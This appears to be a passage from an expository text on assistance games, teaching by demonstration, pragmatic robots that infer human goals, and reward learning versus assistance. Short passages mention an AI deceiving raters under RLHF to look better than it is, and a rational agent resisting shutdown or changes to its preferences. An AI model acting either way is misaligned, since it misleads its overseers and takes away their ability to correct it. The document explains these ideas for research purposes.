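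Now it is the machine's turn. It sees her nod at the weak coffee and shake her head at the strong one, which fits both "weak only" and "weak and medium". A literal machine gives each a probability of ½. A machine that expects the teacher in the table reasons that a person who likes only weak coffee had two clearer pairs to show and would have chosen this one only a fifth of the time:

$$P(\text{weak and medium} \mid d) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/5} = \frac{5}{8}$$

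Further rounds push this towards 1. In the stable solution, a person who likes only weak coffee never shows this pair. A machine that sees the pair can therefore conclude that the person who showed it also likes medium coffee, even though it has never seen her taste a medium cup.

The equations usually have several solutions, and the starting point determines which one the loop reaches. The teacher and the learner therefore need the same starting point, the same list of possible concepts and the same prior. The teacher in this model also chooses examples only for how well they teach, whereas a woman who has to drink the coffee she demonstrates with may prefer a slightly less clear pair.

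Shafto and colleagues tested the model with 73 undergraduates in a game about rectangles. Eighteen of them saw a rectangle and marked points to help someone else guess it. The model predicts that they will put points inside the rectangle in the corners and points outside it close to the edge. After adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points were in corners and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the edge. Students who believed that a helpful teacher had chosen the points also drew rectangles with the points in the corners, while those who picked the points themselves did not. None of the students had an actual partner. The model also fitted the results of two further experiments well, one on typical examples and one on cause and effect.

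*Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied concepts that are harder to teach than rectangles. People taught regular expressions (patterns that match some strings of text and not others) by listing strings that do or don't match. The paper reports that the helpful examples came in clusters, so a learner that treated each example as a separate random draw would miss the information in their order and grouping. The study also adapted an existing learning algorithm to use this information, as a proof of concept.

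### Showing and doing

A demonstration can serve as an example too. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, combined the teacher's equation with IRL to predict how people would demonstrate a reward function. Their model has three steps. A person who is just doing the task follows a path j with a probability given by the Boltzmann rule at each step. An observer who assumes that she is just doing the task infers her reward function R by Bayes' rule. A person who is showing the task picks her path according to what that observer would infer:

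$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observer}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

This model makes a single pass through the loop and assumes a literal observer. The reward along a path affects the person's choice only through what the path reveals about their preferences. The model therefore predicts that people will take detours, and even walk in circles, when doing so makes their preferences clearer, up to a maximum path length that the researchers set.

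The first experiment had 60 participants from the online labour market Mechanical Turk, one of whom the researchers excluded for missing data. Participants moved through a small grid with three possible goals. They could reach the goal in the upper right equally fast by going right and then up or up and then right. But someone who went right first would seem for a while to be heading for another goal, in the lower right. Half of the participants ("Do") earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The others ("Show") earned a bonus based on how well a partner did on the task. The partner would see their moves but didn't know the goal.

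Ho and colleagues counted how often people took the more revealing route to the two goals where the model predicted a difference between showing and doing. People who were showing took it an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people who were showing swerved more often on the way there (0.83 against 0.26 times), perhaps to make it obvious that they were heading straight for the corner between the other two. The choice of route made little practical difference, because each path ended at the goal and so revealed it.

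In the second experiment, the observer had to learn something that would apply to a new grid. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (no points) or dangerous (a loss of 2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round with a prize. Sixty new participants first practised on all eight reward functions; two were later excluded for missing data. The researchers then told everyone which colours were safe. They also told each participant in the Show group that a partner would watch and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards the participant's bonus.

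| Average per participant | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it visited several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth between colours. A literal human with a lot of random error would also wander, so the researchers fitted such a model to the data. It explained the showing group's behaviour less well than the teaching model did.

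The two groups earned the same number of points, because a detour over safe tiles lost none. The experiment showed that people change their behaviour to inform an observer, but it could not show that they would give anything up to do so, as the coffee lover with the pot of tea has to.

Ho and colleagues then gave the human paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which is designed for a literal human. Its estimates were closer to the true values when it learned from showing, whether the paths came from participants or from the two models. Ho and colleagues present the distances only in a chart, so the size of the gain is hard to state. The result extends the earlier grid simulation to human teachers who had no access to the algorithm's calculations. The researchers did help the algorithm by specifying that only the goal tile could be worth more than zero.

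### Demonstrations that cost something

In an assistance game, a teaching human weighs what an action does for the task against what the machine learns from it. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) extends the showing model to include a similar trade-off. Its demonstrator has an *instrumental* goal, such as catching a fish, and a *belief-directed* goal, such as getting an observer to understand how to catch fish. She plans several steps ahead, accounting for how each action can change both the state of the world and the observer's belief. The researchers estimate the weight of the belief-directed goal from behaviour. An assistance game needs no such weight, because the value of improving the machine's belief is exactly the reward it brings later.

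To see whether people would give up points to communicate, the researchers put 80 new participants on a grid where they lost 1 point for every step and 10 for stepping on a red tile, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried the player two squares instead of one. Strong jumpers did this three times out of four and weak ones once in four. People in the Show group knew which kind they had, and won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell which it was.

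A player can reveal the strength of the jumpers by using them often and letting the observer count. She can also try to leap over a red tile, which is a reasonable gamble only if the jumpers are strong, so even a failed attempt is evidence of what she knows. The second method works only if the observer thinks about her reasons. When the researchers simulated a demonstrator who expected the observer to learn from outcomes alone, she used the jumpers more but took no extra risks. The human demonstrators did both. They made about 0.7 more jumps per round than people who were just playing, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. Some of the jumps ended on red tiles, so people risked losing points to be understood.

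Other participants then watched the recorded demonstrations. On the coloured tiles, watching someone who was showing raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of about 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a further factor of 1.14. With the jumpers, 320 observers were also more accurate when they watched someone who was showing, but telling them that she was trying to communicate made no detectable difference. Most of the benefit came from the demonstrator's behaviour, and human observers benefited even when they knew nothing about her intentions.

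The support for these models is less broad than the number of publications suggests. The coloured-tile experiment in *Communication in Action* has the same task and the same 58 participants after exclusions as the 2016 experiment, and appears to use the same data. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, also showed previously collected demonstrations to new observers. The jumper experiment is the independent test, and the one in which people had to give something up to teach.

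### Computing the best lesson

An engineer might prefer to have an algorithm choose the examples. In *optimal teaching*, an algorithm uses an exact model of how the learner learns to compute the fewest or best examples that will lead the learner to the right answer. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, and Brown and Niekum (2019) apply this to demonstrations for machines that use IRL.

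In the coffee example, two cups are enough to teach a literal machine four of the six types. A person who likes all three strengths can taste the weakest and the strongest, and a person who likes only one strength also has a pair that identifies her. A person who likes "weak and medium" or "medium and strong" needs all three cups, because every pair leaves another type possible. An optimal teacher would always give the shortest lesson, but with α = 1, a teacher who likes all three strengths starts with the weakest and strongest cups only half the time.

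A teacher has good reason not to always choose the single best example. Shafto and colleagues point out that doing so is ideal only if she knows the learner's hypotheses, prior and assumptions perfectly. Suppose the machine hasn't ruled out that someone could like weak and strong coffee but not medium. Then tasting the weak and strong cups is no longer enough to teach it her preference, and an algorithm that relied on that pair would stop teaching too early. A person who varied her examples would eventually taste the medium cup.

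Teachers and learners may also perceive the world differently. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared demonstrations with language in a cooperative teaching game and found that this mismatch harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but that demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. A household robot whose sensors differ from its owner's senses is likely to face this problem, and a lesson computed on the assumption that both perceive the same things could fail.

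Optimal teaching also treats the lesson as separate from the work and judges it by the number of examples, whereas a person in an assistance game is making her own breakfast while she teaches. If a third cup is no trouble to her, a shorter lesson has no advantage. If each cup is unpleasant, she may stop before the machine is certain and let it ask her later.

### Teaching a machine instead of a person

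In the experiments on showing, the learner was supposed to be another person. Participants taught because the researchers asked them to and often paid them for the learner's success. The rewards they taught were points that someone else had assigned to tiles, so they knew them exactly and did not have to work out their own preferences. These studies give good evidence that people can teach a simple reward function by demonstration when they have a reason to, but much less evidence about what someone does at home with a machine that is learning in the background.

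Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) included a small pilot study as an appendix to their algorithms paper, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Twelve people aged 18 to 25, ten men and two women, cooked with two virtual robots. Ten of the twelve had a technical background. The experimenter gave each participant a recipe, unknown to the robot, from a set of two to five. The robot and human took turns adding an ingredient, starting with the robot. Each had only two moves, so the robot saw just one of the human's choices before making its last move.

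One robot was derived by solving an assistance game and was designed to learn from a person who was teaching it. The other used IRL and was designed to learn from a person who simply did the task. The experimenter told participants which was which, calling the first a "student" and the second an "observer".

Across all the recipe sets, teams with the student robot succeeded somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four possible recipes. With five, the student robot did significantly better, which is plausible because there was more to learn from that one choice. But each participant tried the five-recipe task only once with each robot, so this finding depends on twelve attempts per robot.

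Ten of the twelve participants preferred the student robot, nine found it easier to work with, and it got higher ratings for fluency, trust and capability. The labels may have contributed, since people might well think better of a robot described to them as a student. Malik and colleagues introduce the study as very preliminary, which fits the data better than the "strong evidence" for the assistance game that they claim in their discussion.

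Many participants said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots, though the study wasn't designed to test this. One explained that with either robot she chose ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. Malik and colleagues see these accounts as a sign that people tend to teach whenever they work with a learner. If so, the student robot did better because it interpreted the same behaviour differently. However, no participant cooked with a robot that already knew the recipe, so there is no record of how these participants act when they have nothing to teach. Teaching is also unusually easy to plan in a task of two moves, and Malik and colleagues expect that people may be less willing or able to teach in a longer one.

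## A machine that expects to be taught

The student robot in that pilot study was a *pragmatic machine*, one that interprets behaviour as if it came from a teaching human. Designing such a machine poses a circular problem. The right interpretation of an action depends on why the human chose it, and a teaching human chooses it for what the machine will conclude from it. So she has to predict the machine's conclusion before she can choose an action, and the machine needs a model of her prediction before it can interpret that action.

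People deal with the same circularity whenever they talk, and the word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) illustrates it with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants a listener to pick one of them and can say only one word. She says "blue". Taken literally, the word fits two objects equally well. But if she had meant the blue circle, she could have said "circle", which fits only one object, so she more likely meant the blue square. Suppose she chooses each word in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would then assign to the right object. She says "blue" half the time when she means the blue square and a third of the time when she means the blue circle. A listener who knows this assigns the blue square a probability of 0.6.

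Further rounds of such reasoning change the answer again, as they did for the teacher and the learner in the model by Shafto and colleagues. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) analyses the limit of this process. In the example, the belief in the blue square goes from 0.5 to 0.6 in one round and approaches ⅔ after many. One way to settle on an answer is to look for a pair of strategies that agree with each other, so that another round would change nothing. Another is to start with a literal player and stop after a round or two. Researchers have tried both on assistance games.

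### Strategies that already agree

The original analysis of assistance games avoided the circularity by having a coordinator give both players a joint strategy before the game began, and it assumed a human who never makes mistakes. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) wanted a solution for people who make mistakes and have agreed on nothing in advance. They took the idea of a stable solution from Shafto and colleagues' psychological model of teaching, but in their version the human teaches only to get better help, as in any assistance game.

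In each turn, she sees the machine's action a^R before she chooses her own action a^H. Fisac and colleagues justify this by noting that people can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it starts to move. Let b be the machine's belief and let Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ) be the total reward that the pair can expect from this point on if her preferences are θ. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule, applied to this shared value:

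$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big)$$

Because Q includes later rewards, she tends to choose informative actions. She can't see b directly, so she has to estimate it, and Fisac and colleagues count her estimation errors as part of the noise.

The machine uses the same formula to interpret her:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

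The machine itself makes no mistakes. It takes the action with the highest expected value, averaged over its belief and over her possible replies:

$$\pi^R(s, b) = \arg\max_{a^R} \sum_{\theta,\, a^H} b(\theta)\, \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

A recursion then joins these parts. The value of a pair of actions is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next turn, in which the machine has its new belief b′ and both players follow the rules above:

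$$Q_{\text{now}} = r_\theta(s, a^H, a^R) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{next}}]$$

Q_now is short for the Q in the formulas above, and Q_next is the same quantity one turn later.

In an ordinary POMDP, the rule for updating the belief is known before planning starts. Here the rule contains Q, the quantity the planner is trying to find. The calculation runs backwards from the last turn, where nothing she reveals can still matter. At every earlier turn, the planner has to find a Q and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. Such a pair is called a fixed point because applying the equations again leaves it unchanged.

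In the example of the morning with the pot of tea, suppose that β = 3, that the machine starts at 50/50 on whether she prefers coffee or tea, and that it will serve her one more drink tomorrow, which counts as much as today's. Suppose also that the machine will bring whatever she makes today. Making coffee is then worth −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 to a coffee lover and pouring the tea is worth 0, so she makes coffee 92% of the time. A tea lover gets 2 from pouring the tea and −1.2 from making coffee, so she almost never makes coffee. Given these probabilities, the machine's best choice tomorrow is coffee if she made coffee and tea if she poured tea, which matches the assumption about what it will bring.

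| | Literal machine | Pragmatic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that a coffee lover makes coffee | 35% | 92% |
| Belief in "coffee lover" if she makes coffee | 0.996 | 0.9999 |
| Belief in "coffee lover" if she pours the tea | 0.39 | 0.08 |

Both machines draw nearly the same conclusion when the person pours coffee, but they interpret tea differently. The literal machine assumes that a coffee lover could easily have poured tea to save effort. The pragmatic machine assumes that a coffee lover would have taken the trouble to signal that preference, so it treats the missing signal as strong evidence that the person likes tea.

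### What waiting means in two kitchens

In the example that Fisac and colleagues worked out in detail, the human also signals by leaving something undone. She and a robot are cooking, and she wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and sliced, toasted bread. Soup also needs the tomatoes puréed, and salad needs chopped spinach. Only the robot can toast or purée, so everything useful she can do for the soup would also be right for a salad.

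She acts the same way with both robots, and on her second turn she waits. The literal robot assumes that she behaves as if it already knew the recipe. Such a person might leave the spinach to the robot, which is presumably why her waiting doesn't change its estimate, and it never works out that she wants soup. The pragmatic robot expects a person who wanted salad to add the spinach. She hasn't, so it concludes that she wants soup, and they finish it together.

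Malik and colleagues describe a similar game in which waiting has another meaning. A sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, while soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. Each player can prepare one portion per turn, and the robot starts with the meat. A literal human chooses at random among the ingredients her dish needs, so she prepares meat or bread if she wants a sandwich, and any of the three if she wants soup. If she prepares bread, a literal robot's belief that she wants a sandwich rises only from 50% to 60%.

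In the optimal joint strategy, she makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would lose her time if she were cooking alone, but the pair needs two turns for either meal, and the sandwich leaves them a spare move that she can use as a signal. Waiting means "soup" in one kitchen and "sandwich" in the other, because its meaning depends on what she would have done if she had wanted the other dish.

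### Success rates with a noisy human

Fisac and colleagues also simulated games with four recipes, in which the robot initially considered all four equally likely. The human and robot earned 1 for the right meal and 0 otherwise, so their average reward is also their success rate. In the standard IRL pair, both the human and the robot are literal.

| Human's reliability | Standard IRL pair | Teaching human and pragmatic robot | Difference in points |
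|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% | 6 |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% | 32 |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% | 52 |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% | 29 |

At β = 5, the cooperative pair succeeds more than twice as often as the IRL pair. At β = 2.5, it does about as well as the IRL pair does with a perfect human.

Nearly all of the advantage disappears at β = 1. Because a whole meal is worth only 1, a cook with that setting is very erratic. Suppose she has four possible moves, one that guarantees the right meal and three that ruin it. She picks the right one 48% of the time at β = 1, 80% at β = 2.5 and 98% at β = 5. If she will probably spoil the meal later, the right move is worth less to her now, which makes her choice even more random.

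The noise also reduces how much the robot can learn from her move. If another recipe has a different right move, seeing hers multiplies the odds in favor of the recipe it fits by 148 at β = 5, but by only 2.7 at β = 1. The robot is right to discount an erratic person's signals, because they look much like her accidents.

The gain is also smaller for a perfect human than for one with β = 5. When the human becomes perfect, the cooperative pair has almost no room left to improve, while the IRL pair improves by 25 points because she no longer ruins meals by mistake.

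Malik and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, got similar results in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. If the robot had the right model of its human, it always succeeded with a perfectly rational teacher and 97% of the time with a noisy one. With literal humans, the success rates were 70% and 48%, respectively.

These comparisons change both players' behavior at once, so they can't separate the benefit of the human's teaching from the benefit of the robot's interpretation. The simulated humans also behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted. Still, the results show that the cooperative solution works despite a fair amount of human error, as long as the robot's model accounts for that kind of error.

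### A ladder with four rungs

Solving for a fixed point at every turn is a lot of work. Lazarski and Fisac, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, take the other way out of the circle and stop after a fixed number of steps. Their machine works through a short ladder of imagined players:

- The literal human acts as if she were working alone and chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with reliability β_H.
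- The literal machine interprets her by IRL and chooses a response, also by a Boltzmann rule, with reliability β_R.
- The teaching human anticipates what the literal machine will believe and do after each of her possible actions. She applies the Boltzmann rule to the resulting total values, again with reliability β_H.
- The pragmatic machine assumes that it is watching the teaching human, updates its belief accordingly and takes the best action.

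Only the pragmatic machine ever acts. The other three exist inside its calculation.

Milli and Dragan had already distinguished the same four types in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). Research on language suggests that about this many levels is realistic for people. According to *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), studies of human communication concentrate on the literal listener, the listener one level up, and the speakers who address each of them, partly because there is evidence that people can interpret speech in this way.

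Lazarski and Fisac also simplify the planning. Their players value each action as if the machine will know the goal for certain after the current step. This estimate is usually too optimistic because it ignores any remaining uncertainty about the goal. Their paper looks for games in which the estimate is exactly right.

### Two shapes and a ceiling on belief

Lazarski and Fisac's example is a building game with four blocks. The human wants one of two Tetris shapes, and the machine doesn't know which. She doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces, so they treat placements that differ only in position or orientation as one action. The machine therefore learns nothing from her first block. It puts the second block on top of the first, which fits both shapes. She places the third, and the machine sees where it goes before placing the last.

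Each of them can put a block at the side or on top. One shape, the L, needs one more block in each position. The other is wider and needs both blocks at the side. Every correct block earns the pair 1 point and every incorrect one costs 1 point:

| Human's block | Machine's block | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
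| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Start with a literal machine, and let b be its initial belief that she wants the wide shape. Assume that she is perfectly reliable. If she wants the wide shape, she must put her block at the side. If she wants the L, both positions are equally good, because a person building alone would have to fill both in the end, so she picks each with probability ½. When the machine sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

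$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1 - b) \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

This is an upper limit on the machine's belief. It is below 1 whenever b is below 1, and a more reliable human can't raise the belief above it, because the calculation already assumes that she is perfect. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, with any number of goals, a literal machine can't become certain in one step if the best action for one goal is also a best action for another that the machine considers possible.

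The machine now has to place the last block. If its belief in the wide shape is p, the side earns 2p on average and the top earns 2(1 − p), so it chooses the side only if p is above ½. The ceiling reaches ½ when

$$\frac{2b}{1 + b} = \frac12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac13$$

If the machine's initial belief b that the human wants the wide shape is below ⅓, a human who does want it can't get it, even if she makes no mistakes. Suppose b is 0.2. If she puts her block at the side, the belief rises only to 0.33, and the machine finishes the L by placing its block on top. If she puts her block on top, the machine becomes certain that she wants the L and finishes it by placing its own block at the side.

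Her predicament arises partly because the game doesn't let her take a block away, shake her head or correct the machine on a later turn. But the underlying problem is fairly common. The literal machine doesn't account for the other way she could have shown it that she wanted the L.

### One more round

At first sight, the teaching human can't exploit this as she is supposed to. If the literal machine always takes its best action, it builds the L whatever she does. Each of her moves is then worth 0 to her if she wants the wide shape and 2 if she wants the L, so she has no reason to prefer either. The pragmatic machine would still learn nothing from her choice.

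Lazarski and Fisac get around this by making the imagined literal machine slightly unreliable. Let x be the probability that it plays side after she plays side, and y the probability that it plays top after she plays top. If b is below ⅓, each of these is the worse response by the literal machine's own beliefs. The literal machine is unsure after a block at the side but certain of the L after a block on top, so it makes the first of these "mistakes" more often than the second, and x is larger than y. With b = 0.2 and β_R = 1, x is 0.34 and y is 0.12, which gives the teaching human these values:

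| Human's block | Value if she wants the wide shape | Value if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 2x = 0.68 | 2(1 − x) = 1.32 |
| Top | −2y = −0.24 | 2(1 − y) = 1.76 |

Her best moves are no longer tied. If she wants the wide shape, she should play side. If she wants the L, she should play top, because the literal machine is least likely to go wrong there. A pragmatic machine that expects a perfectly reliable teacher can therefore infer her goal with certainty from where she puts her block. After a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape is 1, and it puts the last block at the side too. After a block on top, it completes the L by putting the last block at the side. The pair earns the full 2 points in both cases, whatever the machine believed at the start.

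The signals in this game could in principle have other meanings. Lazarski and Fisac suggest that starting from the literal human helps the players settle on the same meanings, because her behaviour is an obvious shared reference point.

### When a single round is enough

More rounds generally change the answer, as they did with the word "blue". Lazarski and Fisac prove that the rounds can stop at the pragmatic machine if the game meets two conditions for the current state and belief.

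The first condition is that every goal has its own signal, so an action that is optimal for a teaching human with one goal is never optimal for a teaching human with a different goal. The second is that signalling loses no value. If she gives the signal and the machine responds as well as possible, the pair must earn the oracle value, which is what they would earn if the machine had known her goal from the start. Lazarski and Fisac call a game that meets both conditions *action-separable*. By their theorem, the teaching human and the pragmatic machine are then an optimal pair for the whole game, in the limit where β_H and β_R grow without bound.

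In the proof, her action identifies her goal, so from then on the machine can act as a fully informed partner would. Signaling this way loses no reward, so the pair achieves the oracle value for every goal. No pair of strategies can do better, and because the two players share one payoff, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Since no two goals can share a signal, there can't be more goals than human actions. The paperclip example doesn't meet this condition, because the human has only three options and θ can take any value between 0 and 1. The pot of tea example has two types of person and two actions, but signalling makes the coffee lover worse off. If the machine already knew her tastes, she would pour the tea on the first day and get coffee from the next day on. Making coffee on the first day instead leaves her 0.2 worse off. Teaching is still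 well worth it in both examples, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

For games that qualify, Lazarski and Fisac offer an algorithm called Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response. It computes how the literal machine would respond to each human action, then finds the best actions for a teacher with each goal. If the same action is best for two goals, or if a signal would earn less than the oracle value, the algorithm reports that the game doesn't qualify. Otherwise it returns a code book that lists the signals for each goal. The running time grows with the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and machine actions. With ten goals and five actions on each side, that is 250 combinations, compared with nearly 49 million at every step for the coordinator. The algorithm also needs the oracle values, which means solving an ordinary planning problem for each goal. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future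 work games in which one action is the best signal for several goals, so that the machine needs more than one step.

### How reliable the teacher has to be

In these results, the machine becomes certain only in the limit of a perfectly reliable human. How quickly a real machine would approach certainty as the human becomes more reliable depends on its starting belief. With b = 0.2 and β_R = 1, the formulas for the block game show that after a block is placed at the side, the pragmatic machine's belief in the wide shape is 0.31 for β_H = 1, 0.53 for β_H = 3 and 0.95 for β_H = 10. A moderately reliable person can therefore just about get her shape, which she never could with the literal machine.

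If the machine starts out 99% sure of the L, however, β_H has to be about 270 before the belief passes ½. The imagined literal machine is now so sure of the L that it is almost equally likely to complete it after either move, so a person who wants the L has almost no reason to avoid the side. A block there is weak evidence against the L unless she reliably acts on very small advantages. With β_H at 270, she would almost always notice and act on a difference of 0.02 points.

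The choice of β_R also matters. If the starting belief is below ⅓, the advantage that separates the two signals shrinks exponentially as β_R grows, and β_H has to grow exponentially to compensate. Above ⅓, a large β_R doesn't cause this problem. If β_R approaches 0, the literal machine responds almost at random, so a person who wants the L also has little reason to prefer the top. Lazarski and Fisac state these scaling rules and point out that a perfectly rational teacher would exploit even a vanishing advantage. But the human has to be most rational when the machine starts out confident and wrong, which is when it most needs correction.

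### What "corrigible" means here

Lazarski and Fisac call the literal machine "incorrigible" in the block game when its starting belief is below ⅓, because no human action can stop it from building the wrong shape. They call the pragmatic machine *corrigible* because the human can get either shape from any starting belief. In *One Step to Alignment* (2026), a senior thesis with the same results, Lazarski explains the word as "responsive to correction".

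In AI safety, "corrigibility" usually means something else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014), which announced its report on the subject, applies the term to a system that cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist being shut down or having its preferences changed. The block game has no off switch, and nobody tries to change the machine's objective. From the start, the machine's goal is to build the right shape, and it is mistaken only about which shape that is. Being able to correct this mistake with a single block is useful, but it is a much weaker property than accepting a shutdown.

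The evidence for the method is also entirely mathematical. Besides the proofs, Lazarski and Fisac calculated the beliefs of the two machines in the two-shape game for a range of starting beliefs and values of β. No people took part, so we can't tell from the results whether a person who wants the L would put her block on top. If she puts it at the side, as a literal human would half the time, the pragmatic machine will build the wrong shape.

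## How this differs from learning preferences first and acting on them later

The robots in the cooking games learned what the person wanted while they were helping her. In most preference learning, a system first works out what people want, and then it or another system acts on the result. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes an ambitious version of this approach, which was to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function for human values, and then train an AI to maximise it. People saw many problems with this plan, and the retrospective presents assistance games as an attempt to address some of them.

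Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the version of this two-stage approach in wide use today. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers raters will choose, and then reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

### Two modules or one

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) compares the two designs. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher and the paper's first author, explained the comparison on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL. In what he calls reward learning, one module guesses θ and passes the guess to a second module, which acts on it. In assistance, a single module does both jobs, and it learns about θ only because that knowledge should help it earn reward later.

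| | Reward learning, as in RLHF | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| The person's role | Judges the outputs she is shown | Acts in the same world as the machine |
| Assumed reason for what she does | She picks the better option, with some noise | She earns the most for the pair, partly through what the machine learns |
| When learning stops | When the reward model is finished | Only when her behaviour has nothing more to reveal |
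| What the machine optimises | The score that the reward model gives | Her true reward, averaged over the machine's current belief |
| Who decides what to ask | A separate procedure | The machine, which weighs a question against its other possible actions |

A team can collect more ratings and fit a new reward model, so in practice learning may stop and restart several times. The first module can also pass on a probability distribution instead of a single guess. The second module would then usually maximise the average reward, though Shah notes that a cautious designer could have it maximise the worst case or the fifth percentile.

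The difference in what the machine optimises, shown in the table, underlies a common complaint about RLHF. If an answer looks better than it is, a rater who can't tell will prefer it, and the reward model will learn to score the appearance highly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) lists incentives for deceptive behaviour among the drawbacks of RLHF that assistance games resolve. In an assistance game, the person's approval is only evidence about θ, so the machine gains no reward by winning it through deception. This follows from how the game is defined, but a machine with a poor model of her could still misread her approval.

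Shah compares how trained systems behave, not how they were trained. Training with human feedback can produce a system that behaves like an assistant, asking questions and revising its guess about the goal as it works. It can also produce one that settles on a goal and pursues it. We therefore can't tell which kind of system a language model is just from knowing that it went through RLHF.

### Reward learning as a restricted assistance game

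Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two restrictions, which they call "two-phase" and "communicative". Both terms have technical definitions, but Shah says they mean roughly what one would expect. In the kitchen, during the first phase, the machine can only ask questions, the person can only answer them, and neither can affect the coffee. During the second phase, the person does nothing and the machine acts alone.

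After the last answer, the machine cannot learn more, because it never observes the reward and the person no longer does anything it could learn from. Its belief about θ is therefore fixed, and the best it can do is maximise the reward averaged over that belief, which is the second module's job. The first phase matters only through the belief it produces, which is the first module's output.

Reward-learning problems are a special case of assistance games, most of which allow things that reward learning rules out. The paperclip example was almost a reward-learning problem, since the human acted first and the machine afterwards. But her two items counted towards the total, so she was working as well as communicating.

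### A pie, a paint colour and a mixing bowl

Shah's main example of behavior that the restrictions prevent involves a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot can't reach her, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make it now, ask about the filling when she gets home and then finish the pie.

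Suppose the crust takes an hour and the rest takes 40 minutes. A robot that guesses has the pie ready when she arrives, but picks the right filling only one time in three. A robot that must finish learning before it starts to bake serves the right pie an hour and 40 minutes after she gets home. The assistant makes the crust before she arrives, so it serves the right pie after only 40 minutes. It does this by planning to ask her about the filling later and to act on her answer. A machine with separate modules for learning and acting can't make such a plan.

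Shah and colleagues argue that alternating between learning and acting, with ten steps of one, then ten of the other, and so on, doesn't achieve the same result as long as the modules don't exchange information. They included this design because people often suggested it. In the pie example, nothing would make the acting module stop after the crust, because it has no information that an answer is coming.

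In another of Shah's examples, a household robot designed only to learn θ might start by asking when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint the house and where she would hide if aliens landed, since all of these are facts about her preferences. A sensible assistant would leave the last question until aliens had landed and the answer mattered.

The reason is easy to see with numbers. What a question is worth to the machine is the improvement it brings to later decisions, minus its cost c:

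$$\text{value of asking} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(a) \mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(a)] - c$$

Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to a person wanting coffee or tea. As before, the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Asking is worth 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 more than guessing. Now suppose the machine also assigns equal probability to the person wanting blue or green paint, with the same rewards, but will have to paint the house only with probability p. Asking about the colour now is worth 0.5p − 0.1, which is negative if p is below 0.2. Asking only if the painting comes up is worth 0.4p. Waiting is better by 0.1(1 − p), which is the penalty for asking multiplied by the chance that the answer is never needed.

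A rule that counts only information ranks these questions equally, because each yields exactly one bit. Jeon and colleagues suggest such a rule for choosing what kind of feedback to request, although they add that a designer can subtract a penalty for the person's time. A two-stage designer could also take p into account and drop the question about paint, but she can't postpone it, because all the questions have to come before the work. If Alice will be unreachable on the day of the painting, though, the machine should ask her now.

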